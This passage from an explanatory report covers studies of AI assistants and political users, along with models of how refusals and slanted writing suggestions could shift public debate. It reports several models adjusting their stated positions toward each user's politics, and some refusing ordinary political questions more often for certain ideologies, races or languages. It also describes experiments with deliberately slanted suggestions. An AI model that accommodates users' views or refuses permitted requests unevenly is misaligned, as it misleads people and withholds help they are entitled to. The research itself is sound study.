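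It's less clear that Claude's position moved with the user. It answered strong conservatives about seven times as often as strong liberals, so the two sets of answers may come from different sorts of conversation. Timoneda addressed this with a method from the economist David Lee, which discards the surplus answers from the group that got more of them. For Claude, the surplus is 86 percent of its answers to conservatives. Discarding the highest-scoring 86 percent gives one limit on the true difference, and discarding the lowest-scoring 86 percent gives the other. The method assumes that changing the user's identity in one direction can only add answers. Claude's limits are −0.4 and 4.6 points, so the two groups may have differed only in how often it answered them, not in what it said. DeepSeek's limits are 7.8 and 8.4 points, which indicates that what it said did change with the user's identity.

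The scripts may explain part of Claude's gap. The strongly conservative user ends by calling for a complete ban with no exceptions, and every one of Claude's replies argued for exceptions, such as for rape or ectopic pregnancy. Since Claude was already arguing with this user, it isn't so surprising that it took a position a few messages later. The strongly liberal user says abortion should be "legal, full stop", and Claude took a side in only 10 percent of its replies to that. But the scripts also differ in their language, since the conservative one calls abortion murder and the liberal one talks about healthcare and a woman's doctor. Other scripts for the same two identities might have produced a different gap.

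DeepSeek and Mistral refused about three-quarters of the direct questions, so their earlier replies to the user's closing statement mattered more than their answers. DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals, and Mistral's averaged 3.7 and 8.3. Timoneda added this analysis after registering the study, so it's exploratory.

### The same systems on other topics

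All six systems moved toward the user's view of pineapple on pizza. Claude, for example, averaged 4.5 with users who hated it and 8.2 with users who loved it. Timoneda concludes that the restraint on abortion is a choice rather than a missing ability. The pizza control does rule out inability, but it can't show that anyone at the companies made a decision, because the study measured behaviour rather than intent.

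A model's type also changed with the topic. On Catalan independence, Claude became an abstainer and refused 96 percent of the time. DeepSeek became an engager, and its average position ranged from 1.7 for firm supporters of Spanish unity to 9.8 for firm supporters of independence. Grok took a position in 56 percent of its answers to the firmest unionists but only 5 percent of its answers to the firmest supporters of independence, a wider gap than Claude's on abortion.

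Users mostly got the same answer where the evidence or a moral norm is settled. All six systems condemned Nazism to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On climate change, where a score of 10 represents the scientific consensus, the scores of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral each varied by no more than 0.2 points across users. Grok scored 9.6 with an anonymous user and 6.8 with a strong sceptic. Gemma kept to the consensus when it answered, but it took a position only about half the time with sceptics and at least 96 percent of the time with other users.

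The politics a user reveals on one subject may also affect an assistant's answers on another. After the abortion questions, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. Of the 46 positions Grok gave to strong opponents of abortion, 16 (35 percent) were a bare "Yes", an answer it never gave to supporters of abortion rights. The user had just asked Grok to guess their politics, which makes a carry-over more likely than in ordinary use. The two judges also scored one-word answers differently, and under Claude's scores alone the effect isn't statistically significant.

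### How an average hides the difference

Timoneda had run the abortion script on an earlier model, Grok 3, in February 2026. That version accommodated both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives when it took a position. By July, Grok 4.3 averaged 4.4 with strong liberals. It also answered strong conservatives more often, in 16 percent of cases instead of 1 percent. Yet if refusals count as the midpoint of the scale, the overall average barely changed, from 5.10 to 4.72. The cause of the change is unknown. Only GPT-5.5 judged this comparison, and some of the averages are based on a few dozen answers.

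An invented example shows how much an average can leave out. Equal numbers of supporters and opponents of rent control ask four assistants about it. An auditor scores each reply from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly for) and scores refusals as 5.

| Assistant | Supporters of rent control get | Opponents get | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A balanced view (5) | A balanced view (5) | 5 |
| B | Agreement (8) | Agreement (2) | 5 |
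| C | A refusal (5) | A refusal (5) | 5 |
| D | A refusal (5) | A view for (7) or against (3), equally often | 5 |

If the bias score is the distance from the midpoint, all four score zero, even though B gives the two groups opposite answers and D answers only one group. An auditor who compares the groups before averaging will detect B, but D's two groups still average 5 each, so detecting D requires a separate count of refusals.

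How an auditor scores refusals can also distort a comparison between groups. DeepSeek's position on abortion moved 1.53 points for each step along the five-step identity scale. Scoring refusals as 5 lowers that figure to 0.36, so DeepSeek's position appears to hardly depend on the user's identity. On climate change, the same scoring raises Gemma's figure from 0.20 to 0.69, because Gemma refused mainly sceptics.

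### Refusals by ideology and race

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues told the model directly who was asking. They wrote 2,700 short user biographies that combined ideology, race, gender, age and education, and placed each one before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. The model had to answer on a five-point scale.

Except for two Llama models from Meta, every open-weight model with usable data refused less than 1 percent of the time on the first attempt. The three models below, including the closed model Claude Haiku 5.5, refused more often and unevenly.

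| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

In both Llama models, the gap in refusal rates between conservatives and liberals appeared on every topic. On Gaza, for example, Llama 3.1 refused conservatives 64.9 percent of the time and liberals 50.1 percent. Race mattered even more for that model, which refused users described as Indigenous 43 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 percent for every other group. Llama 4 Scout refused white users most often, at 11.9 percent, followed by Indigenous users at 11.2 percent.

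Claude Haiku 5.5 refused conservatives most often. But when Timoneda asked about abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 refused strong conservatives least often. The models and the tasks both differ, so neither result supports a general claim about how Claude treats conservatives.

Accommodation was much more widespread than uneven refusal. All eight main models with enough data shifted their answers towards the ideology in the biography. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points on the five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. Race, gender, age and education had small effects on the position a model took, even where race had a large effect on whether it answered.

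### The same question in Russian

An assistant can also infer something about the user from the language of a request. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared chatbots' responses to political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English. According to Timoneda's summary of the results, Google's chatbot, then called Bard, refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19 percent of those asked in English. It refused in Russian even when Google's search engine would have supplied the information.

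Bard may have been unusual. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian systems, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused very often in Russian, but most other systems refused at similar rates across languages. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* found that models refused political questions more often in Chinese than in English, though the gap between Chinese-made models and the rest was larger than the gap between languages.

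A user who reads only Russian can't ask in both languages and compare the answers, as a bilingual user can. They may not be able to try another company's assistant either, since Euronews (2026) reports that European sanctions and regulatory action have significantly restricted access to Western models in Russia.

### Giving an opinion is not the same as writing an article

None of these experiments involved asking an assistant to write anything on a user's behalf. Timoneda's scripted users demanded the assistant's own view and pressed for it twice, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked for survey ratings. An assistant can refuse to say what it thinks about abortion and still write excellent articles for both sides. Gemma refused all 900 times in the abortion conversations, but we can't infer from this how it would handle Tom's article. Many people would also say that an assistant should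 decline to give an opinion.

The closed models also ran through their developers' programming interfaces. The companies' own apps may add instructions about political topics, so people using those apps might get different responses.

The studies show that some models vary both their willingness to answer and the positions they take according to the user's politics. To find out whether the same happens with writing, a researcher could keep the scripts and change the last request. Some supporters and some opponents of rent control would ask for an article in favour of it, and the rest of each group would ask for an article against it. If each group got better drafts for its own side, that would be accommodation. If articles against rent control were weaker whoever asked, the difference in quality would depend on the side argued, as in the paired tests. If opponents got weaker drafts of both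 articles, it would depend on who was asking.

### Entrenching opinions or tilting them

These patterns would affect opinion differently. Suppose half of an assistant's users support rent control, at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and half oppose it, at 30. If the assistant accommodates everyone by agreeing with them, and this moves each person two points further from 50, the groups end up at 72 and 28. The average stays at 50, but both sides are more entrenched, and the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 44.

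If the assistant helps supporters and refuses opponents, and only the supporters move, the groups end up at 72 and 30. The average shifts to 51, and the distance between the groups also grows, but by half as much. Accommodating only one side, as Grok does on abortion, would work the same way.

Accommodating both sides leaves the average unchanged only when the two groups are the same size and equally responsive. With 60 opponents for every 40 supporters, the same two-point movements would lower the average from 46 to 45.6, towards the majority's view.

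The two-point movements are invented. Timoneda used scripted users, who have no opinions to change, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues state that they didn't test effects on real users. The direction isn't certain either. Claude took sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative positions with strongly conservative users, so an answer could have challenged such a user as easily as encouraged them. A refusal would have left their view unchanged.

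## What people do when one option is easier than another

Timoneda's scripted users kept pressing for an answer no matter what the assistant replied. Whether a real person keeps going depends partly on how much effort it takes. Suppose Tom would spend up to 40 minutes to get an article against rent control into the paper. Writing it from scratch would take 90 minutes. A finished draft would leave 15 minutes of checking and editing, so he would go ahead. The bullet points he got leave 70 minutes of work, so he drops the idea.

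In general, a person argues for a position when

*v* > *c* − *h*

where *v* is the value of making the argument, *c* is the effort it takes unaided and *h* is the effort the assistant saves. All three are in minutes, and *v* is the longest the person would be willing to spend. Suppose the assistant saves *h*₁ minutes for the side it favours and *h*₂ for the other side. The difference changes what a person does only if

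*c* − *h*₁ < *v* ≤ *c* − *h*₂

For Tom, this is 15 < 40 ≤ 70. Someone willing to spend two hours would write the article with either kind of help, and someone willing to spend only five minutes would write it with neither. Uneven help therefore mostly stops people who care moderately. The remaining articles from their side come from its keenest supporters, so that side may look more extreme as well as smaller.

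### A small gap in a public consultation

Suppose a city invites public comments on its rent-control plan, and 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents ask an AI assistant for help writing one. Of those who get help, 80 percent finish, compared with 50 percent of those who don't. If help never stops anyone from finishing, then in each group 500 people would finish with or without it, 200 wouldn't finish either way, and 300 would finish only with help.

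Now suppose the assistant helps every supporter but refuses a fifth of the opponents. Supporters send 800 comments. The 800 opponents who get help send 640 comments, and the 200 who are refused send 100, for a total of 740. The supporters' share rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent (800 of 1,540), although nobody has changed their mind.

The number of lost comments is the share of requests refused, times the drop in completion, times the number of people, or 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 60. Partial help can reduce comments as much as refusals do if it is common enough. If 40 percent of opponents get a weak outline, and this lowers their completion rate only from 80 to 65 percent, the loss is again 60 comments (0.4 × 0.15 × 1,000).

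An official who reads comments for their arguments might not notice a shift of two percentage points. Even if the assistant refused every opponent, opponents would still send 500 comments, and the supporters' share would be about 62 percent. These results depend heavily on the invented 30-point gap between people with and without help. Nobody has measured that gap for political writing, but researchers have measured how much small differences in effort affect other choices.

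### What research on defaults can tell us

Much of this research concerns the default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option is already in place or takes least effort. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) recounts a well-known experiment on organ donation. When donating was the default, 82 percent of participants chose to donate, compared with 42 percent when not donating was the default. When participants had to choose without a default, 79 percent donated. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people who were willing to donate but didn't take the extra step of opting in. Tom is in a similar position after a refusal, since he is willing to argue but now has an extra step to take.

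*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out version of a choice, in which people got the option unless they declined it, with an opt-in version. The opt-out version raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was 27 percentage points.

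A 30-point gap in completed comments is therefore not absurd, but the effects of defaults varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten weren't significant, and in two the default significantly backfired. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and, though the evidence is weaker, smaller effects on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold their consumer preferences less strongly. If so, defaults should have less effect on people who have already decided to write to a newspaper about rent control.

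It's also unclear how much of the default effect comes from effort. People may keep a default because changing it is a nuisance, because they take it as a recommendation, or because they already think of it as theirs and don't want to lose it. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design involved each of these causes. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but the rating for ease was not significantly related to the size of the effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about this result because the ratings were rough and few studies made opting out laborious. They contrast these studies with Chile, where people who didn't want to be organ donors once only had to tick a box when renewing an identity card but later needed a notarised statement.

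If recommendations matter more than effort, the inequality leaves out one effect of the assistant's hedging. Tom might take the hedging as a sign that his case is weak and lose interest in making it. That would lower *v* rather than *h*, and a better draft from another assistant might not restore his interest.

Later work has cast doubt on large average effects. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a different and broader collection of studies on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. The original analysis had found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which fell to 0.04 after the reanalysis corrected for journals' preference for positive results. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12. The range for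 the corrected estimate was 0 to 0.43, so it remained unclear whether such nudges work on average.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used the same collection and also found much smaller averages, but they named defaults as an exception. They based the exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. That meta-analysis's own check for publication bias suggested that, if anything, large effects were missing. The statistics blog Data Colada goes further than either critique and argues that an average over such different interventions is meaningless, corrected or not. That seems right for the present purpose, because an average over organ donation, pensions and shopping can't predict how many people will abandon a letter to the editor.

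Default effects can also fade. According to White, 86 percent of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50 percent when they had to sign up. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found that many employees later left their firms and withdrew much of the money, and that many opted out of automatic increases in their contributions. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports that at firms that introduced automatic enrolment and automatic increases together, the estimated gain in saving fell from 3.5 percent of income to 0.8 percent when the researchers based it on employees' actual behaviour.

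Employees have years to reverse a pension default, but a consultation closes on a fixed date, and Tom can't add his comment afterwards. As with the pension, later conversations, news and arguments with friends can all undo any effect the assistant had on his opinion.

### Inconvenience as a form of censorship

Governments have used inconvenience to discourage people from reading things. In her book *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes censorship through fear of punishment from censorship through friction, which makes information slower or harder, but not impossible, to reach. A determined reader gets around a blocked website, but someone with a passing interest reads something else.

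Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether removing friction is enough to make people read foreign news. They studied university students in Beijing, 1,400 of them between 2015 and 2017, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by a Stanford research centre. Some students, chosen at random, received free access to the uncensored internet, while others stayed behind the ordinary censorship.

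Free access alone didn't lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. It reduced the effort to almost nothing, but so few students valued the information that their behaviour hardly changed.

Chen and Yang also gave some of the students with access a temporary reason to use it. According to a summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, these students could earn $2.50 for a quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the New York Times. After the quizzes stopped at four months, the students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had received access alone. By the end of the experiment, 23 percent of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access.

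The students also became more pessimistic about China's economic growth and more sceptical of the government's performance. On a scale combining all the measured outcomes, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile, according to Lantern. When a student who read foreign news learned of a sensitive event, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly, but Chen and Yang calculated that this effect was too small to spread the knowledge through the student body.

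These results suggest two limits on the effort model. First, making something easier does little for people who don't want it, so an assistant that writes excellent articles for rent control won't produce many from residents who have no interest in housing. Effort could matter more for Ruth and Tom, who had already decided to write. Second, the value of an activity can change, as it did for some students who came to want foreign news after reading it for a while. A person who gets good help with a first political article may want to write a second, while someone who gets a refusal may never ask again. The effect of uneven help would then grow over time, but nobody has tested this. The students' opinions changed because they read new information, whereas a user who is refused loses help expressing an opinion they already have.

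### How a refusal feels

Researchers have studied refusals by AI assistants mainly by asking people how satisfied they are. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with a mix of true and false answers that AI models had written in advance. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 answers were replaced by refusals, some of which gave a reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

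Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale, yet they were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. Explaining refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when there were two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four, a difference that could have been chance. Refusals made no significant difference to people's overall opinion of the system, so a user can dislike a particular refusal without thinking less of the assistant.

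Nahar and colleagues left out polarising topics such as politics and religion, and their refusals expressed inability rather than disapproval. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) found that people react worse to disapproval than to inability. He analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time, refusals on technical grounds 16 percent, and refusals on ethical grounds 8 percent. Answers that expressed an ethical concern but still did the task won 38 percent. The prompts weren't the same in each category, so the win rates may differ for other reasons. Voters were more forgiving of ethical refusals when the prompt was clearly sensitive, for example because it involved something illegal, but a request to write about rents isn't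 sensitive in that way.

The wording of a refusal also affects how people react to it. In Wester, Schrills and colleagues' *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024), participants found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and generally appreciated replies that steered them towards something else. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of reply, from a flat refusal to full compliance, using 3,840 ratings from 480 people. Participants liked full compliance best, followed by a vague, general answer that never mentioned declining anything. The vague answer cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Ratings were almost the same whether participants were told to imagine a harmless or a malicious reason for asking.

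That vague answer is much like Tom's outline. If people barely mind partial help, they have less reason to complain or try another assistant. A flat refusal delays Tom by perhaps a minute, because he knows at once that he has to go elsewhere, but an outline may persuade him that an AI can't do better with his argument. Partial help could then leave his side with fewer articles than open refusals would. This is a guess, since all four studies measured satisfaction or preference, not what people did next.

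### Whether people carry on

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured users' behaviour rather than their satisfaction, though only within a single conversation. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and comply with a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev treated this as a natural experiment. In two large collections of real conversations with 15 models, he compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the request.

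The data gave precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. Simply comparing refused and answered requests would often have exaggerated the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner anyway. Adjusting for this reduced the apparent drop for the model Koala-13b from 21 points to 3, which was no longer statistically significant.

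The reaction also depended on the users. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with more risky requests. Among the GPT-3.5 users in that sample, 78 percent of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further.

Kireyev studied only requests that a moderation program rated as at least slightly risky, and many of the users were enthusiasts testing the models. Someone who leaves a conversation may finish the work by hand or open another assistant. His figures therefore can't replace the invented 30-point gap in the consultation, but they show that some people give up after a refusal and others become more persistent. The effect on public argument depends on how many people do each.

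### When a refusal has the opposite effect

The table uses the consultation example again, with invented numbers as before. The assistant refuses to help 200 of the 1,000 opponents of rent control, and supporters send 800 comments.

| What the 200 refused opponents do | Comments from opponents | Supporters' share |
|---|---|---|
| All give up | 640 | 55.6% |
| All carry on unaided, and half finish | 740 | 51.9% |
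| Half get help from another assistant, and the rest carry on unaided | 770 | 51.0% |
| All get help from another assistant | 800 | 50.0% |
| All carry on unaided out of annoyance, and 90 percent finish | 820 | 49.4% |

Switching can cancel the effect completely if people realise they need to switch and the alternative doesn't lean the same way. If more than 80 percent of the opponents who were refused help finish their comments, the refusals increase the number of comments against rent control.

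Writing can also affect the writer, which a count of comments doesn't measure. Tom may think harder about an article if he has to write it himself. He may then persuade himself further, or discover that he can't answer an obvious objection. If the assistant writes everything, he may not think about the matter at all. So an assistant that refuses to help Tom could reduce the number of articles on his side while making him more convinced of his view.

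Resentment could have a similar result. Psychologists call the urge to recover a freedom that someone seems to have taken away "reactance". If Tom concludes that the assistant is biased against him, he may become more attached to his position and write about the refusal as well as the rents. An open refusal seems more likely to provoke reactance than a weak outline. None of the studies of refusals measured whether people held their original opinion more strongly afterwards.

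### The missing experiment

To find out whether refusals change what users argue and believe, researchers would have to refuse help at random to people arguing a contested position, then measure what they write and believe. None of the studies described here did this. Kireyev's review of earlier research on how users react to refusals lists ratings and votes but no measure of political belief, and Nahar and colleagues' review doesn't mention such an experiment either.

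The experiment could use a real consultation on rent control. Researchers would ask people for their opinions on a range of local issues, wait a few weeks so that those answers were no longer fresh, and then invite them to send a comment. Everyone would receive the same payment whether they wrote or not. The researchers would randomly assign people on each side to one of four conditions:

- an assistant that writes a full draft for either side
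- an assistant that offers only a hedged outline
- an assistant that refuses
- no assistant

The group that never had an assistant is needed because a refusal withholds help and may also annoy or discourage the person. Comparing the refused group with this group would isolate the reaction to being refused. Comparing the full-draft group with it would show the effect of the help itself.

The assistant should refuse supporters and opponents equally often, so that the experiment doesn't favor one side in the consultation. The researchers could still estimate each side's response separately and calculate the effect of an assistant that refused one side more often. Participants should be free to use other tools, because switching to them might cancel the effect of refusals, and a ban would hide that. The researchers would ask participants afterwards which tools they had used.

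The main outcomes would be whether each person sent a comment, how persuasive readers found it, and what the person thought of rent control that day and a month later. Everyone would answer the opinion questions, including those who wrote nothing. Otherwise the refused group's answers would come only from its most committed members, and refusal would appear to strengthen opinions even if it had changed none.

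The effect on writing would be much easier to detect than the effect on belief. If refusal lowered completion from 80 to 50 percent, a study with about 40 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. To have the same chance of detecting a shift in opinion of 0.1 standard deviations, it would need about 1,600 people in each group, although the earlier opinion survey would reduce that number somewhat.

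A company that runs an assistant could get part of the answer more cheaply with Kireyev's method. Its model probably already refuses some political requests at random, as GPT-4.1 did with the Wikipedia page on anti-abortion movements. The company could survey consenting users who made nearly identical requests but received different replies.

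## How suggestions change what people write

Researchers have randomly assigned people to receive slanted inline suggestions, but nobody has yet randomly assigned people to be refused help with a political argument. The suggestion experiments began with phone keyboards, several years before ChatGPT.

### From restaurant reviews to self-descriptions

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, first examined the suggestions themselves. They trained a phrase-prediction system on restaurant reviews from Yelp, where the average rating is 3.59 stars out of 5. They used equal numbers of reviews at each star rating to keep good reviews from dominating. Raters still judged the phrase the system suggested at the start of a sentence more positive than the reviewer's actual words in 164 of 263 cases.

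Thirty-eight people then wrote four restaurant reviews each on their phones, two about better-than-average experiences and two about worse ones. The keyboard's suggestions were skewed towards positive phrases for half of the reviews and negative phrases for the other half. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one. That difference was about three-quarters as large as the effect of one extra star in the writer's own rating.

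The amount of negative content didn't change significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" keyboard offered slightly more positive phrases than negative. The star ratings people gave after writing didn't differ significantly between the keyboards either, but a study of 38 people could easily miss a small change of opinion.

Suggestions can also change a text without favouring any view. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people write captions for 12 photographs each. Depending on the photograph, the keyboard always showed three suggested words, never showed any, or showed them only when the system was confident. Captions written without suggestions contained an average of 6.7 words that the system wouldn't have predicted, compared with 5.6 when suggestions were always shown. For example, someone who might have written "hitter"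 or "baseball player" could settle for "man".

People may have left out other words altogether. Arnold and colleagues conjecture that someone about to type "a green tennis court" might see "tennis" on the keyboard after typing "a", tap it, and never mention the colour. Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because people without suggestions had to type every letter and still wrote longer captions. The researchers also warn that the result may not carry over to persuasive writing.

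*AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (Poddar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suggestions affect what people write about. The researchers asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website and analysed 192 of the texts. Each person wrote with one of three assistants, each trained on Airbnb hosts' profiles to favour a different topic: hobbies and interests, hospitality, or work and education.

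| Average number of words about | Assistant favouring interests | Assistant favouring hospitality | Assistant favouring work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 40.7 | 28.8 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 |

People wrote more than twice as much about work when the assistant's suggestions favoured it. The effect was weaker for hospitality, which people writing for such a site tend to mention anyway.

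Accepted suggestions don't seem to account for all the extra words. After Poddar and colleagues adjusted for the number of suggested words each person accepted, people with the interests assistant still wrote more about their interests than people with the work assistant. Just reading a suggestion about hiking may remind someone that they hike. The adjustment isn't conclusive, though, because people chose how much to accept. The two researchers who sorted the sentences by subject also knew which assistant each person had used.

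### An assistant with an opinion

Jakesch and colleagues tested whether suggestions could have the same effect on a public issue. They chose the question "Is social media good for society?" because people have mixed views on it but are usually willing to think about it. Their 1,506 American participants each wrote at least five sentences in reply to a post on a discussion page resembling Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 with one that criticised it.

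The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About a second and a half after the writer stopped typing, a suggested continuation appeared letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word, request another or keep typing. The researchers put a hidden instruction before the text, telling the model to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. This didn't work reliably on its own, because when a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions did too. So they also hid a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, the model argued for the intended side in 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested and in 62 percent of its endings for sentences the writer had begun.

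By default, then, the model tended to go along with the writer, and the researchers had to counteract that tendency to make it express a consistent opinion. An ordinary assistant would probably favor one side less consistently, especially once the writer has taken a position.

The 500 independent judges labelled 9,223 sentences. When people wrote alone, 28 percent of their sentences argued that social media is good and 38 percent that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that the favourable assistant made people 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant made them 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably ratios of odds, not of percentages. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28 to about 44 percent with the favourable assistant, and the share of critical sentences rose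 from 38 to about 55 percent with the critical one.

Each assistant shifted the average post by about 0.29 points, or half a standard deviation, on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society). No group had a neutral assistant, so comparing either assisted group with people who wrote alone mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of getting any suggestions at all. But the two assistants moved the posts in opposite directions, which only the slant can explain.

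Most participants didn't just accept whatever the assistant suggested, even though they were paid and could have finished sooner that way. On average, they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting a suggestion, and only 11.5 percent of sentences came entirely from the assistant. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the assistant write more than three-quarters of the post.

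The assistants influenced hasty writers more. Each assistant shifted the text by 0.38 points among people who finished in less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 points (0.34 standard deviations) among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences. So convenience explains only part of the effect. Because people chose their own pace, these figures don't show that making a hasty writer slow down would halve the effect.

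After writing, participants answered the survey question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Of those who had written alone, 35 percent said it was, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. This is less than half the shift in the posts, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

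Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the task, so the result depends on comparing the randomly assigned groups. Only about 14 percent of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so the result is unlikely to come from participants trying to please the researchers. However, the survey came minutes after the writing and covered a single issue on which few people have entrenched views.

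The posts leaned towards the assistant's side by about the same amount from the first sentence to the last. If the assistant's arguments had gradually convinced people, the gap between the groups should have grown as they wrote. The constant gap is evidence that the suggestions affected how people went about writing.

### Reacting instead of composing

*Reactive Writers* had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant and interviewed each of them immediately afterwards. The interviewers played back the session, including every suggestion, and stopped at key moments to ask what the person had been thinking. The study also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 462 of them from people who had written without an assistant.

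They describe a three-stage process that begins with attention capture. People usually begin writing by searching their memory for something to say, and they pause while they search. Each pause prompted the assistant to make a suggestion. One interviewee, a trained writer, had stopped to compose the next thought when a sentence appeared: "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The interviewee started typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing.

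In the session logs, people with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers estimated that the natural pauses of people writing alone would have triggered only 72 seconds of suggestions. People probably spent the other 40 seconds or so reading suggestions and deciding what to do with them.

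Next, writers start to include the suggestions they agree with. Deciding whether they agree replaces working out what they think, and it takes less effort. Weak agreement was often enough. One person accepted sentences because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because those problems are real. Several admired the assistant's prose, and one took its polish as a sign that the assistant knew the subject. Two came to trust the assistant enough to accept suggestions before they had finished reading them.

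In the last stage, personalization, writers shorten the accepted text, replace words they wouldn't use and add examples from their lives, but they usually keep the underlying idea. One interviewee accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people and then felt a need to explain from personal experience why it was true. Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. A participant who disliked social media kept getting favourable suggestions about it and began writing rebuttals to them, so the assistant was still supplying the topics.

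For the reanalysis, the researchers used a language model to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction" accounted for 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text in posts written with it. Across all topics, each suggestion a person saw was associated with about 4.4 extra words on its topic, about two of which the person typed rather than accepted from the assistant.

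Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 in the text that people typed themselves. If 20 percent of people would write about loneliness without a suggestion, multiplying the odds by 3.97 raises that to about 50 percent, which makes people about 2.5 times as likely to mention it, not four times. Multiplying the odds by 1.65 raises it to about 29 percent.

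Some of this association may arise because the assistant continues whatever is already on the page, so a person who starts writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. *Reactive Writers* describes its evidence as "not strictly causal". The text that people typed themselves may also include suggestions they read and retyped.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups is safer, because the writers' own interests can't explain the differences between them. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with friends and family. But someone who has been drawn into writing a more critical post will naturally mention more harms, so the comparison can't show whether the suggestions changed people's topics or their verdict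 first.

### Why writers felt in control

The interviewees generally denied that the assistant had steered them. One noticed the post drifting away from a neutral position but wasn't worried, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". Another cited the suggestions they had rejected as proof that they hadn't been influenced.

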